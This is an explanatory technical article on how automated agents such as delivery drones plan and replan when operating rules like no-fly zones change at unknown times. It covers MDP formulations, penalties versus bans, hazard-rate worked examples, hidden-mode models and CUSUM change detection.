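# Replanning when rules and constraints change at unknown times

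## Planning when the rules may change without warning

Replanning means acting on a plan based on present information, then making a new plan when that information changes. Robots, drones and other automated agents use it when the rules can change while they act. Suppose a delivery drone is ten minutes into a flight from a depot to a clinic, following the shortest route that the airspace rules allowed at take-off. A rescue helicopter then heads for a road accident two kilometres ahead of the drone, and the aviation authority closes the airspace around the site. The drone's route now runs through the middle of a no-fly zone. Whether the drone can still obey the rules depends on its distance from the zone, its battery charge, and what it did before the closure.

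An operating constraint, such as a no-fly zone, limits which states or actions are currently open to an agent. Constraints that change on a known timetable are comparatively easy to plan around. The planner in *Multi UAVs Preflight Planning in a Shared and Dynamic Airspace* (2026) computes "safe flight intervals" for each point on the map, the periods when a drone can pass or wait there without hitting an obstacle or entering an active no-fly zone. It then looks for a path through those intervals, delaying take-off if necessary. The planner needs each zone's start and end times in advance to compute these intervals.

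*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) includes a test world that comes closer to the drone's problem. Drones cross a grid with ten red zones, and each zone from time to time vanishes and reappears somewhere else at random. The user who sends the drones out gets no warning of when or where. This world is still fairly easy, because a zone never reappears on a cell that holds a drone and the zones never box a drone in, whereas real closures can do either.

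### A decision problem with a clock in it

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S (for the drone, its position and remaining charge), a set of actions A (fly north, climb, land) and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In the frozen-lake example from *Decision-Making under Non-Stationarity*, a set of tutorial slides by Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay, an agent on ice moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

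A reward R(s, a) attaches a number to each action in each state, say a positive one for a delivery and a small negative one for energy spent. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions from states. Its value at a state s is the expected sum of all the rewards that follow, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

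To plan, in this framework, is to look for a policy with the highest value.

That formula assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward, which is no longer true when a zone appears. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) instead represents a changing world as a sequence of MDPs, one for each time step, Mₜ = ⟨S, Aₜ, Pₜ, Rₜ, γ⟩, so the available actions Aₜ and the reward Rₜ can both change between steps. Values then depend on time too, so the cell over the accident site may be a good place to be at noon but forbidden five minutes later.

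Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can explore distant places but not later times, so adding time to the state is not enough to make the usual planning methods work. An agent could learn when the closure comes if it could fly the same afternoon repeatedly, but it flies that afternoon only once.

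### Penalty or ban

A designer can write an operating constraint into an MDP either by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks the constraint, or by removing the forbidden states or actions from the model.

*Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (Kim and Kurniawati, 2025) penalizes a simulated rescue helicopter for flying in no-fly zones. The helicopter has to reach two victims on the Cap Corse peninsula in Corsica without knowing when the no-fly zones will change. It earns 2,000 points for reaching each victim and another 20,000 for reaching both. It loses 2,000 points in a collision, 5 for every step, and a further 20 for every step inside a no-fly zone.

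With those numbers, the penalty for trespass is small. Without discounting, each extra step of a detour reduces the total reward by 5, so flying straight through scores better whenever going round would add more than four steps for each step inside the zone. Discounting favours trespass further. The experiment uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 20,000 due in 100 steps is worth about 7,300 now, and one more step of delay reduces that by about 73, which is more than the penalty for three steps of trespass. The flight that Kim and Kurniawati illustrate does go round a zone, but the reward does not guarantee this.

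A ban cannot be traded off against other goals. In *Adaptive Long-range UAV Flight Planning using Monte Carlo Search Trees*, Dong, Kernot and Liao-McPherson (2026) plan medical deliveries by fixed-wing drone. The drone should arrive with as much energy left as possible, but its position at time t must never lie in Ωₙ(t), however much energy entering it would save. Ωₙ(t) is a set of infinitely tall cylinders whose centres, radii and number can all change with time.

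Kim and Kurniawati use a penalty instead of a ban so that the helicopter can enter a zone on purpose to escape something worse. US law has a similar exception. Under the *In-flight emergency* section of the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, a remote pilot may deviate from any of the drone rules in an emergency that requires immediate action, to the extent necessary to meet that emergency. A fixed penalty also lets a drone enter a zone when it is merely running late, which the legal exception does not allow.

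In some problems, keeping the penalty and making it large does not work. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on MDPs with side conditions, gives an example with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 for the task and −1 for compliance. In the right state, it earns 1 for each. Suppose that only the immediate step counts, that the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and that its expected compliance score must not fall below zero. It follows that the best permitted policy on the left is to stay with probability 2/3 and move otherwise.

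Compliance can be folded into a single reward with a weight λ, so that moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and breaks the limit. If λ is above 1, it never moves and gives up reward it could have had. At exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, including those that break the limit, so no weight singles out the right policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows more generally that no reward function that stays fixed over time can express a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

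These results matter when the rule limits an average. When the rule instead prohibits certain cells outright, and the problem has finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a ban as long as some policy is certain to avoid those cells. The penalty and the ban give different results when no such policy is left, for instance because a prohibited zone has opened on top of the drone. A planner that uses a penalty still returns a plan, the best-scoring route through the zone, while a planner that uses a strict ban returns nothing. The drone is then in a dead end, a state from which it cannot reach the goal or cannot comply with the rules, and someone must have decided beforehand what it does there.

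Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, add an objection to penalties based on accountability. They write about training neural networks, but the argument applies to drones with little change. An outsider can check a stated limit, whereas a penalty weight only sets how much a violation counts against other goals. An engineer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement, and the change can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences but object to them for requirements that are supposed to be non-negotiable.

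Bans can also be written in different ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ones. A loose version caps the expected total cost of a whole run, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still include violations (steps on which the agent breaks a rule then in force). A strict version requires the cost to stay under a limit at every step with probability 1, and the limit may vary from step to step, like the speed limit along a road. But the whole sequence of limits is part of that problem's definition, while the drone over the accident site is given only the current limit.

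### Four questions about a change

Research on changing environments groups together situations that have little in common. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Bektas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit of simulated environments that change, sorts earlier work by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it can know the new value. For rules that change at unknown times, it helps to treat one part of "how it changes" as a separate question, which gives the following four questions.

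A headwind alters the transitions in the planning problem, since the same action now takes the drone somewhere else. A no-fly zone alters the reward or the set of permitted actions, but not the transitions. A method that copes well with drifting wind may not help with a rule that takes effect instantly.

An announced change is one where the agent is told the new rule when the change happens, or earlier. The time between the announcement and the rule taking effect is called notice. If the change is unannounced, the agent can only infer from its observations or rewards that something is different.

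Does the agent learn the new rule in full? Keplinger and colleagues give the case of a driving system whose training videos contained no rain. When it rains, a detector can easily flag the pictures as unfamiliar, yet the system's model of how the car handles is still the dry-road one. A drone that receives the bare alert "restriction ahead", with no boundaries, is in the same position. (NS-Gym lets an experimenter set the level of notification separately for this reason.)

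Whether the agent has probabilities for future changes is independent of the other questions. A drone may get an instant, exact message about every closure and still not know the odds of the next one, while another may have ten years of closure statistics but no radio to receive news of current closures. When Kim and Kurniawati write that their helicopter has "no predictive model" of the zones, they are saying only that it lacks such probabilities.

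The main designs for such an agent differ in how they account for future rule changes. A replanning agent uses no probabilities. It plans as if the present rules will last, and plans again when it observes a change. A change-modelling agent plans with probabilities for when and how the rules will change, so it may accept a longer route today because the shorter one could close. A reserve-keeping agent also uses no probabilities, but it has a list of possible changes and takes only steps from which it could still comply after any change on the list. For example, an aircraft using this design might keep a fallback route to a field where it can land and stay, and refuse any step that would put the field out of range.

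Lecarpentier and Rachelson's method is similar to keeping a reserve. Their planner is given no probabilities for future changes, only a bound on how fast transitions and rewards can drift, and it plans for the worst drift within that bound. This suits slow changes. A closure that takes effect between one step and the next would exceed any tight bound, and a bound loose enough to allow it would make the planner prepare for closures everywhere at once.

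### The replanning loop

A replanning agent goes round a loop of planning, acting, comparing and replanning.

The agent first builds what Lecarpentier and Rachelson call a snapshot, an ordinary MDP whose transitions and rewards are fixed at their current values. It then searches ahead in the snapshot for a good course of action. Dong and colleagues do this with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations and focuses on the promising ones. Their model includes a wind forecast and can include zones that move with time, so it may well cover changes that have already been announced, but it leaves out unannounced ones.

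Next, the agent carries out part of the plan, usually a small part. Kim and Kurniawati's helicopter commits to up to 15 moves before it plans again, which makes the search easier but slows its response if a zone appears partway through those moves.

The agent then compares what it finds with what the plan assumed. In R-HTN, the agent first tests whether its current state breaks a directive, such as "avoid any red zone", and then whether its next action would. If so, it substitutes the permitted move that brings it nearest to its destination. When the zone later disappears, the agent takes the reopened path. This check takes little computation and keeps the next step out of a zone, but it doesn't detect when a zone further on has just closed the only route the battery allows. To detect that, the agent has to test the whole remaining plan against the new rule.

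After a rule change, a system often replans in a hurry, and a half-finished replan can be worse than the old plan. *Planning for Operational Control Systems with Predictable Exogenous Events* (Brafman, Domshlak and colleagues, 2011) describes a call centre that needs all its current staff when it learns of a coming surge in calls. The search first updates the value of the current policy, which drops because there are too few staff for the surge. The option of dismissing staff still has its old value from quieter times, so it briefly looks better. A system that acted on these values could send people home just before the surge.

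The loop can perform well. Kim and Kurniawati's planner completed 90 of 100 simulated missions with ten seconds of planning time and 58 with one second, while none of the three rival methods completed more than 28 at any time limit. None of the four methods had a forecast, so the result reflects the quality of the search and doesn't show whether a forecast would have helped. Under the penalties listed above, a completed mission may also include violations.

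More search cannot fix the snapshot itself. The value it gives a state assumes that today's rules will hold forever, and as Lecarpentier and Rachelson note, this does not match the true value when the rules change. Replanning corrects the plan after the change, but it cannot recover the battery charge that a drone has already spent flying toward a place it may no longer enter.

### Why plan without a forecast at all?

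The textbook way to handle outside events is to estimate a probability for each one and compile it into the transitions of the MDP, which any standard algorithm can then solve. Brafman and colleagues set out to replace this approach. They raise three objections to it, drawn from systems that run call centres and power grids.

There are too many possible events to plan for every combination in advance. If 20 areas can each be open or closed, there are more than a million combinations, even ignoring how long each closure lasts. Many events also have no useful probabilistic model. Even accurate probabilities become useless once short-notice information arrives, as when a heat wave warning makes the long-run frequency of heat waves irrelevant. Brafman and colleagues prefer to keep a default policy for normal conditions and, when a specific prediction arrives, adjust the policy for as long as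 the disturbance lasts. Their system models what an event would do, without a standing estimate of how likely it is.

A replanning agent does have a forecast, and an extreme one, because planning on the snapshot means acting as if the hazard rate (the probability that a change comes in the next step, given that it has not come yet) were zero. Even if the agent cannot get the rate right, a rough guess might work better than zero. *Orienteering Problem with Uncertain Time-Varying Rewards* (2026) gives an example of a rough forecast in service robotics. The robot sees the current reward at every location but does not know future rewards, so it estimates them and updates the estimate at each step.

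After this reply, the objection about numbers looks weakest, since a planner need not list every closure separately. A single probability that something will close the corridor may be enough. The lack of useful probabilities is a more serious problem. If the estimate is too high, the drone takes a detour on every flight, and if it is the same for the whole map, the drone has little reason to prefer one route to another. A rough forecast may therefore not help the planner choose between routes.

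The value of knowing the prior odds of a change depends almost entirely on how much notice the agent gets compared with the time it needs to respond. In one of Brafman and colleagues' examples, a call centre hears of a surge three days ahead and can recruit extra staff in one day, so it loses nothing by carrying on as normal for two days, and prior odds are of little use to it. A drone whose airspace closes around it without notice needs several minutes to get clear, so it can prepare only before the message arrives.

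## A worked example: three agents and a corridor that may close

This routing problem has only four possible outcomes, so it can be solved by hand, but the three agents still behave differently in it. A drone has to fly from a depot to a clinic. The short route takes 6 steps and, after the third, enters a corridor that may close. The long route takes 10 steps and never closes. The two routes meet only at the depot and the clinic.

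After each of the drone's first three steps, if the corridor is still open, the aviation authority closes it with probability h, the hazard rate. A closure is permanent, and the drone receives notice of it immediately. The last possible closure comes when the drone is at the corridor's entrance, and a drone already inside may finish its flight. The drone must move on every step, so it cannot wait to see whether the corridor closes.

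If the corridor closes after step k, the drone flies k steps back to the depot and then 10 steps by the long route. Including the k steps already flown, the total is 2k + 10 steps, which is 12, 14 or 16 for k = 1, 2 or 3.

### Choosing a route with plenty of charge

The replanning agent sees an open corridor, compares 6 with 10, and always sets out on the short route. The corridor stays open throughout with probability (1 − h)³. It closes after step 1 with probability h, after step 2 with probability h(1 − h), and after step 3 with probability h(1 − h)². Weighting each total by its probability gives the expected cost in steps:

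6(1 − h)³ + 12h + 14h(1 − h) + 16h(1 − h)²

At h = 0.05 the four terms are 5.14, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.72, which add up to 7.13. At h = 0.3 they are 2.06, 3.60, 2.94 and 2.35, which add up to 10.95.

The change-modelling agent works out this sum before it leaves and compares it with 10. The sum equals 10 when h is about 0.22. Below that value, both agents fly the same route. Above it, the change-modelling agent takes the long route.

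At the switching point, the corridor has about a 52% chance of closing during the approach. The replanning agent's assumption that the corridor will stay open is therefore wrong more often than right, but its choice of route is still as good as the alternative. The agent takes 2, 4 or 6 more steps than it would have on the long route if the corridor closes, and 4 fewer if it stays open.

The replanning agent does worst at h = 2/3, where its expected trip is 12.52 steps, about 2.5 more than the long route. At higher hazard rates the loss shrinks, because the corridor tends to close while the drone is still near home. At h = 1 the drone always turns back after one step, and the trip takes 12 steps.

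### The same flight with 15 steps of charge

Now suppose the drone's battery lasts 15 steps. The drone can still deliver after a closure at step 1 or step 2, since those flights take 12 and 14 steps. After a closure at step 3, it has 12 steps of charge left but needs 13 to reach the clinic. It can return to the depot, but there is no spare battery there, so the delivery is at a dead end. If a stranded delivery counts as 100 steps in total, the last term of the sum becomes 100h(1 − h)².

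At h = 0.2, the replanning agent's expected total is now 20.51 steps, against 10 for the long route. Stranding contributes 12.8 of those steps, though its probability is only 12.8%. The switching point drops from h = 0.22 to about 0.04, where the chance of stranding is 3.7%. The replanning agent's largest expected loss rises from 2.5 steps to 13.9, at h of about 0.38. Faster replanning would not reduce this loss, because the drone already receives notice of the closure immediately.

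The 100-step penalty for a failed delivery matters as much as h. If the penalty were 1,000 steps, the change-modelling agent would switch at an h of about 0.004. Somebody has to choose the penalty, and it might reasonably be far higher for blood than for a parcel.

The reserve-keeping agent needs neither number. It checks whether 2k + 10 fits the battery for every k at which the corridor could close. With 15 steps of charge, the check fails at k = 3, so the agent takes the long route. It is never stranded, but it flies 4 extra steps whenever the corridor stays open. It has to check the whole route before leaving, because an agent that looked only one step ahead would fly out two steps, refuse the third, and turn back to take the long route, for a total of 14 steps.

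When the reserve-keeping agent has 16 steps of charge, the short route passes the check for any value of h, so the agent takes it. Its expected cost then equals the replanning agent's. The table gives expected costs in steps.

| h | Chance of a closure | Replanning, 16 steps of charge | Change-modelling, 16 | Replanning, 15 | Change-modelling, 15 | Reserve-keeping, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
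| 0.01 | 3% | 6.24 | 6.24 | 7.06 | 7.06 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 7.13 | 7.13 | 10.92 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 8.13 | 8.13 | 14.93 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 49% | 9.76 | 9.76 | 20.51 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 10.95 | 10 | 23.30 | 10 | 10 |

A reserve-keeping agent can also end up with no plan. With 9 steps of charge, it cannot complete the long route and the short route fails the check, so it stays at the depot. At h = 0.05, a replanning agent with the same battery would deliver on 86% of flights. *StochSIPP* (Kemisetti, Shperberg and Sung, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated warehouses where every route to the goal passed through a gate that might be shut. Planners that required a 70% or a 100% chance of safety on every stretch returned no plan. The paper's own planner reached the goal in every trial because it planned to observe each gate before committing to it. That works when a gate seen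 open stays open, but the drone's corridor may close after the drone has seen it open.

### Putting the rule into the state

The change-modelling agent's calculation generalizes to other rule changes. The designer adds the current rule to the state, so that "two steps out, corridor open" and "two steps out, corridor closed" become different states, and gives the rule its own transition probabilities. In this example, an open corridor closes with probability h and otherwise stays open, and a closed corridor stays closed.

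The solution of this larger problem runs backwards from the corridor's mouth. If the corridor is open there after the last possible closure, 3 steps remain. Write V₂ for the expected number of steps still to come when the drone is two steps out and the corridor is open, and V₁ and V₀ likewise for one step out and for the depot. Then

V₂ = 1 + 3(1 − h) + 13h
V₁ = 1 + (1 − h)V₂ + 12h
V₀ = 1 + (1 − h)V₁ + 11h

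In each line, the 1 is the next step, and the last term covers the case where the corridor closes and the drone must fly home and go round. At h = 0.05 the values are 4.5, 5.875 and 7.13, and the 7.13 agrees with the direct sum.

The solution also covers positions the agent would not have chosen. With 15 steps of charge, the 13 in the first line becomes 97 (the penalty of 100, less the three steps already flown). At h = 0.2, the expected remaining total for a drone two steps out is then 22.8 steps if it flies on and 12 if it turns back. The change-modelling agent would therefore turn back while the corridor was still open, whereas the replanning agent would fly on.

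In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang give the general version, which they call a hidden-mode Markov decision process. Each mode is a decision process with its own transitions and rewards, but all modes share the same states and actions. Their standard example is a lift controller in a building that may be in a morning rush, an evening rush or a quiet period. Let X(m, n) be the probability that mode m gives way to mode n, and Yₘ(s, a, s′) the probability that action a leads from state s to s′ in mode m. The probability that action a leads from state s in mode m to state s′ in mode n is then X(m, n) × Yₘ(s, a, s′).

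This format can represent a no-fly zone as well as a rush hour. *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014) points out that a designer can always rewrite a change in the permitted actions as a change in transitions and rewards.

The modes are "hidden" because the lift controller cannot observe the current mode and has to infer it from incoming calls. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent acts on probabilities over states it cannot observe. A drone that is told of every closure knows the current mode, so its problem remains an ordinary MDP, though a larger one.

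Treating the modes separately also leaves fewer probabilities to learn than a general POMDP does. With M modes, N states and K actions, a hidden-mode process has N²MK + M² probabilities, and the equivalent POMDP has M²N²K. For one of the test problems, a traffic light with 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, the totals are 393 and 1,152. In *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001) also tackle the planning problem directly instead of using a general POMDP solver.

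The savings depend on having few modes. With the 20 open-or-closed areas of the earlier example, the matrix X has about a trillion entries. If the areas change independently, the matrix can be filled from a closing rate and a reopening rate for each, but the planner must still handle a million versions of every position. Kemisetti and colleagues measured similar growth in their exact planner, which took 0.002 seconds with two uncertain gates to observe at once and almost 40 seconds with six. Larger cases did not finish in the time allowed.

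The hidden-mode model also assumes that modes change independently of what the agent does. This is reasonable for a drone and a rescue helicopter, but less so for a trader whose own orders move the market. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still uses the same basic structure, in which a Markov chain switches the environment between modes the agent doesn't observe. The model also needs the probabilities of mode changes, and this requirement is harder to meet. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) note in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* that designers rarely know the distribution of change times.

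### How long a rule lasts

With a single number h, a change is equally likely at every step, however long the current rule has been in force. Hadoux and colleagues object that this is often unrealistic. A lift controller may make a decision every second, but a rush hour lasts for hours and is not as likely to end in its first second as in its last.

Suppose that temporary airspace closures last 60 minutes on average, and that the chance of reopening in the next minute is the same however long a closure has lasted. Then 15% of closures end within ten minutes and 13% last more than two hours. A closure that has already lasted 50 minutes is still expected to last another 60. If the authority actually books closures by the hour, all three figures are badly wrong, and a drone that relied on them might fly home when it had only ten minutes to wait.

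Hadoux and colleagues instead use a semi-Markov model, which draws each mode's length, when the mode begins, from any distribution the designer chooses. The state contains the mode, the position and the time remaining in the mode, which falls by one at each step. When the time remaining reaches zero, the model draws the next mode and its length. A designer could get the same effect in a hidden-mode process with a separate copy of each mode for every possible remaining time, but a closure of up to 60 steps would need 60 copies.

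Solving either model exactly is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast on all large cases. Hadoux and colleagues therefore sample possible futures. On random problems with 50 states and 20 modes, they compared a standard sampling planner with one that tracked exact probabilities for the mode and its remaining time. The second planner earned about four times as much reward with 64 samples per decision, and 55% more with 1,024. Both planners had the true probabilities for mode changes and durations, so the gain came from making better use of them.

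In *SPARROW* (Sahak, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a robot learns from experience how long blockages last. It drives through corridors that people, chairs and other objects block temporarily, and it can wait, take another route or spend five seconds identifying the obstacle. For each type of obstacle, it estimates a survival curve S(c), the probability that a blockage lasts longer than c seconds. If a blockage has already lasted c seconds, the probability that it lasts at least u more is S(c + u)/S(c). In the simulations, an obstacle becomes less likely to clear at any given moment the longer it has been there, so the robot should expect a longer remaining wait.

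Waiting would change the answer in the drone's corridor too. Suppose the three possible closures came at fixed times, and a drone with 15 steps of charge could spend the first step on the ground at the depot. It would then be at most two steps from the depot when any later closure happened, so it could always deliver. At h = 0.05, its expected total would be about 7.8 steps including the wait, well below the long route's 10.

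*Reach-avoid semi-Markov decision processes with time-varying obstacles* (Li and Guo, 2025) uses "semi-Markov" in a different sense, to describe the time an aircraft spends in each position before moving on. The obstacles follow a known schedule, with a given set Bₙ forbidden at step n. Adding a step counter to the state turns this into a problem with fixed rules, since "position 1 at step 4" can be forbidden while "position 1 at step 5" is not. In the paper's numerical example, the best chance of reaching the target from position 2 is 0.56 if the obstacle stays at position 1, and 0.66 if it alternates between positions 0 and 1. The schedule changes the chance of success in this example, but the best action is the same throughout.

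Li and Guo maximize the probability of reaching the target safely within a time limit, rather than minimizing expected cost. Under that objective, a change-modelling drone with 15 steps of charge would take the long route at any h strictly between 0 and 1, because only the long route always succeeds. It would behave exactly like the reserve-keeping agent and would no longer need the figure of 100.

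### What a wrong forecast costs

An error in h hurts the change-modelling agent only if it leads to the wrong route. With 16 steps of charge and a true h of 0.05, an estimate of 0.2 is four times the true value but harmless, because it is still below the switching point. An estimate of 0.3 sends the drone the long way, which loses 2.9 steps. The opposite error, estimating 0.05 when the true h is 0.3, loses about 1 step.

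With 15 steps of charge, too low an estimate of the rate can add up to 13.9 steps to the expected total, while too high an estimate adds at most 4, so an agent in doubt should lean towards the higher figure. For example, an agent that estimates 0.03 when the true rate is 0.2 takes the short route, for an expected total of 20.5 steps instead of a possible 10. One that estimates 0.05 when the true rate is 0.01 loses only 2.9 steps.

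Justifying the short route takes a fair amount of data. If h were 0.04, the corridor would have about a 5% chance of staying open through 25 flights, with three chances to close on each flight. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, an operator would therefore need about 25 flights without a closure, all under unchanged conditions on the route.

An agent can also estimate the overall chance of a closure correctly but get its timing wrong. At h = 0.05, that chance is 14.3%. If every closure came after step 1, the short route would average 6.9 steps, and the drone should take it. If every closure came after step 3, the same route would average 19.4 steps, but the drone has 15 steps of charge. An agent that assumes a constant hazard rate would estimate 10.9 steps in both cases, which is too high for the first and much too low for the second.

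Sahak and colleagues measured how much an imperfect forecast slowed their robot by comparing it with a version that had the true survival curves. Over the first 20 trips, the learning robot took 22.6 seconds longer on average. From trip 51 onwards the gap was 2.5 seconds, even though the error in its curves had fallen by only 13%. This fits the corridor example, where an estimate only needs to be on the right side of the switching point. A better forecast is also of little use to a planner that misjudges its own later options. OSCAR, an older planner, assumes the robot will wait out every later blockage. When the researchers gave it the true curves, it did slightly worse in three of six settings than with its own estimates, although the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

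Hedging against a bad forecast also means giving up some performance when the forecast is right. *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions* (2022) studies a traveller who discovers blocked roads only on reaching them. With one blocked road, any deterministic strategy that keeps the route within 50% of the shortest possible length when the forecast is right can lead to a route at least nine times the shortest length when it is wrong. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for a skier who must decide when to stop renting skis and buy them, given a probability forecast of the season's length.

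A designer can limit the damage from a wrong forecast by using the forecast only to choose among plans that are safe without it. Kemisetti and colleagues' planner enters a stretch only after confirming that it is safe, and uses probabilities only to reduce the expected arrival time. Wrong probabilities can slow it down, but they cannot cause a collision as long as its sensing and timing are accurate and the stretches it takes as certain really are safe. The 50 test maps each had a short route through a gate that was open half the time and a long route that was always safe. The planner arrived in 11.6 time units on average, compared with 14.1 for planners that always took the long route. Planners that counted on the gate being open reached the goal in only about half the trials.

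The corridor can close after the drone has seen it open, so the drone's safety check has to be the reserve-keeping agent's battery rule. A drone that applied this rule before considering h would take the long route with 15 steps of charge, whatever its forecast, and would choose by h with 16. A wrong forecast could then add at most 4 steps to its trip on average, and could never strand it.

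## When the only sign of a change is the reward

The drone in the corridor received a message the moment the corridor closed. Suppose instead that nobody announces the closure, and the only sign of it is a lower reward for flying there. The drone can still use the replanning loop, but comparing the world with the plan is now a statistical problem. When a reward differs from what it expected, the drone has to decide whether the difference is noise. It will keep abandoning good routes if it replans at every difference, but it will go on breaking the rule if it waits until it is nearly certain.

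Chen and colleagues note that an external sensor sometimes removes the problem, for example when a car can measure road friction directly. Without such a sensor, the agent has to test for changes using what it already observes.

### The CUSUM test

The standard test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. In the simplest version, the agent knows the probability density of rewards before the change (p₀) and after it (p₁), but not when the change will come. Say rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean falls from 1 to 0 when an unannounced penalty takes effect.

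For each reward x, the agent computes log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)), using the natural logarithm. The result is positive if x is more likely under the new distribution and negative if it is more likely under the old one. For these two bell curves it simplifies to ½ − x. The agent adds this number to a running total W, and sets the total back to zero whenever it would become negative:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ½ − xₙ)

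The agent declares a change when a running total, W, reaches a threshold. Suppose the agent adds 0.5 minus each reward to W, and sets W to zero whenever it would go negative. If W starts at zero, rewards of 1.2 and 0.9 leave it at zero. If the next three rewards are −0.3, 0.6 and −0.1, W moves to 0.8, 0.7 and then 1.3.

The resets matter because the change may come late. Without them, the total would be about −500 after 1,000 ordinary steps, and the agent would need another 1,000 steps after the change to bring it back to zero.

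The speed of detection depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution differs from the old:

D(P₁ ‖ P₀) = ∫ p₁(x) log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) ) dx

This is the average amount that one reward adds to the total after the change, ignoring resets. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, it is d²/(2σ²). In the example it is ½, because rewards average 0 after the change. Before the change they average 1, so each reward takes ½ off the total on average, and only a run of unusually low rewards can raise it much.

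*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) sets the threshold at the logarithm of the mean time between false alarms, which leads to the approximation

detection delay ≈ log(mean time between false alarms) / D(P₁ ‖ P₀)

The numerator is the evidence the agent needs, and the denominator is the evidence it gains per step. If the agent accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it needs evidence of log 10,000 ≈ 9.2. It gains ½ per step, so detection takes about 18 steps. The drone's short route through the corridor took 6 steps, so with this much noise the drone would usually reach the clinic before it noticed the closure.

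Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the mean fell by 0.5 instead of 1, the delay would rise from 18 steps to about 74. For a fall of 1, making false alarms a hundred times rarer would lengthen the delay only to 28 steps. A richer signal can shorten the delay a great deal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a language model starts making things up, estimates a divergence of 3.5 per token from 33 combined measurements. With that much divergence, detection would take fewer than three observations at the original false-alarm rate.

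The approximation becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. In the example, a threshold of 9.2 gives a false alarm roughly every 60,000 steps. A threshold of about 7.4 would be enough to limit false alarms to one every 10,000 steps, with a delay of about 15 steps.

The limit on false alarms is set as a time rather than a probability because, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the change comes at a fixed but unknown moment. This suits an agent that has no forecast of when the change will come. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) states that CUSUM is exactly optimal for any given limit on false alarms, if tests are judged by their average delay under the least favourable data before the change.

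### When the new rewards are unknown

An agent facing an unannounced rule rarely knows p₁. Chen and colleagues therefore use a version of CUSUM that needs only the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of past rewards. To catch a fall, the agent computes

Wₙ = min(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Rₙ − μ₀ + ησ₀)

and declares a change when W is far enough below zero. The designer chooses η, which sets how large a fall the agent should tolerate. With μ₀ = 1, σ₀ = 1 and η = 0.5, this is the earlier test with the sign reversed.

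Chen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated warehouse with room for five items. The agent orders stock each morning, customers arrive at random, and average demand shifts on day 1,000. When demand fell from 4 items a day to 1.8, the agent took 228 days to detect the change if it followed the ordering policy it had learned for high earnings, and 96 days if it always kept the warehouse full. When demand doubled from 2 to 4, the delays were 175 days and 19 days, respectively. False-alarm rates were about 1% or lower throughout. The delays differ because an agent that keeps little stock cannot detect a rise in demand when its shelves are empty by evening whether or not demand has risen.

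Keeping the shelves full is the best way to detect changes, but it costs money, so a different policy earns more. Chen and colleagues combine the two policies by adding a second, lower threshold. Once W passes it, the agent fills the warehouse until it has confirmed or ruled out the suspected change. Averaged over 10,000 simulated runs, this earned more than using a single threshold. After a few suspicious rewards, a drone could similarly choose the route that would best show whether something has changed. But if it suspects a new no-fly zone, it would have to fly through the zone to find out this way.

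Even after a prompt alarm, the agent still has to learn the new rule. Chen and colleagues' agent discards its learned values and starts learning again, so it performs poorly for a while after the detection delay. If the new rule is announced, an agent avoids the delay and much of the relearning, so stronger guarantees about lost reward are possible.

### Restarting and forgetting

*Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023) uses a Bayesian test that does not need the new distribution in advance. At every step, the algorithm adds a forecaster that predicts the next observation using only the data since that forecaster started. If an outcome has occurred m times in those n observations, and there are O possible outcomes, the forecaster gives it a probability of (m + 1)/(n + O). The algorithm then multiplies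 each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to the observed outcome. When a newer forecaster has more weight than the one started at the last restart, the algorithm discards its data and restarts.

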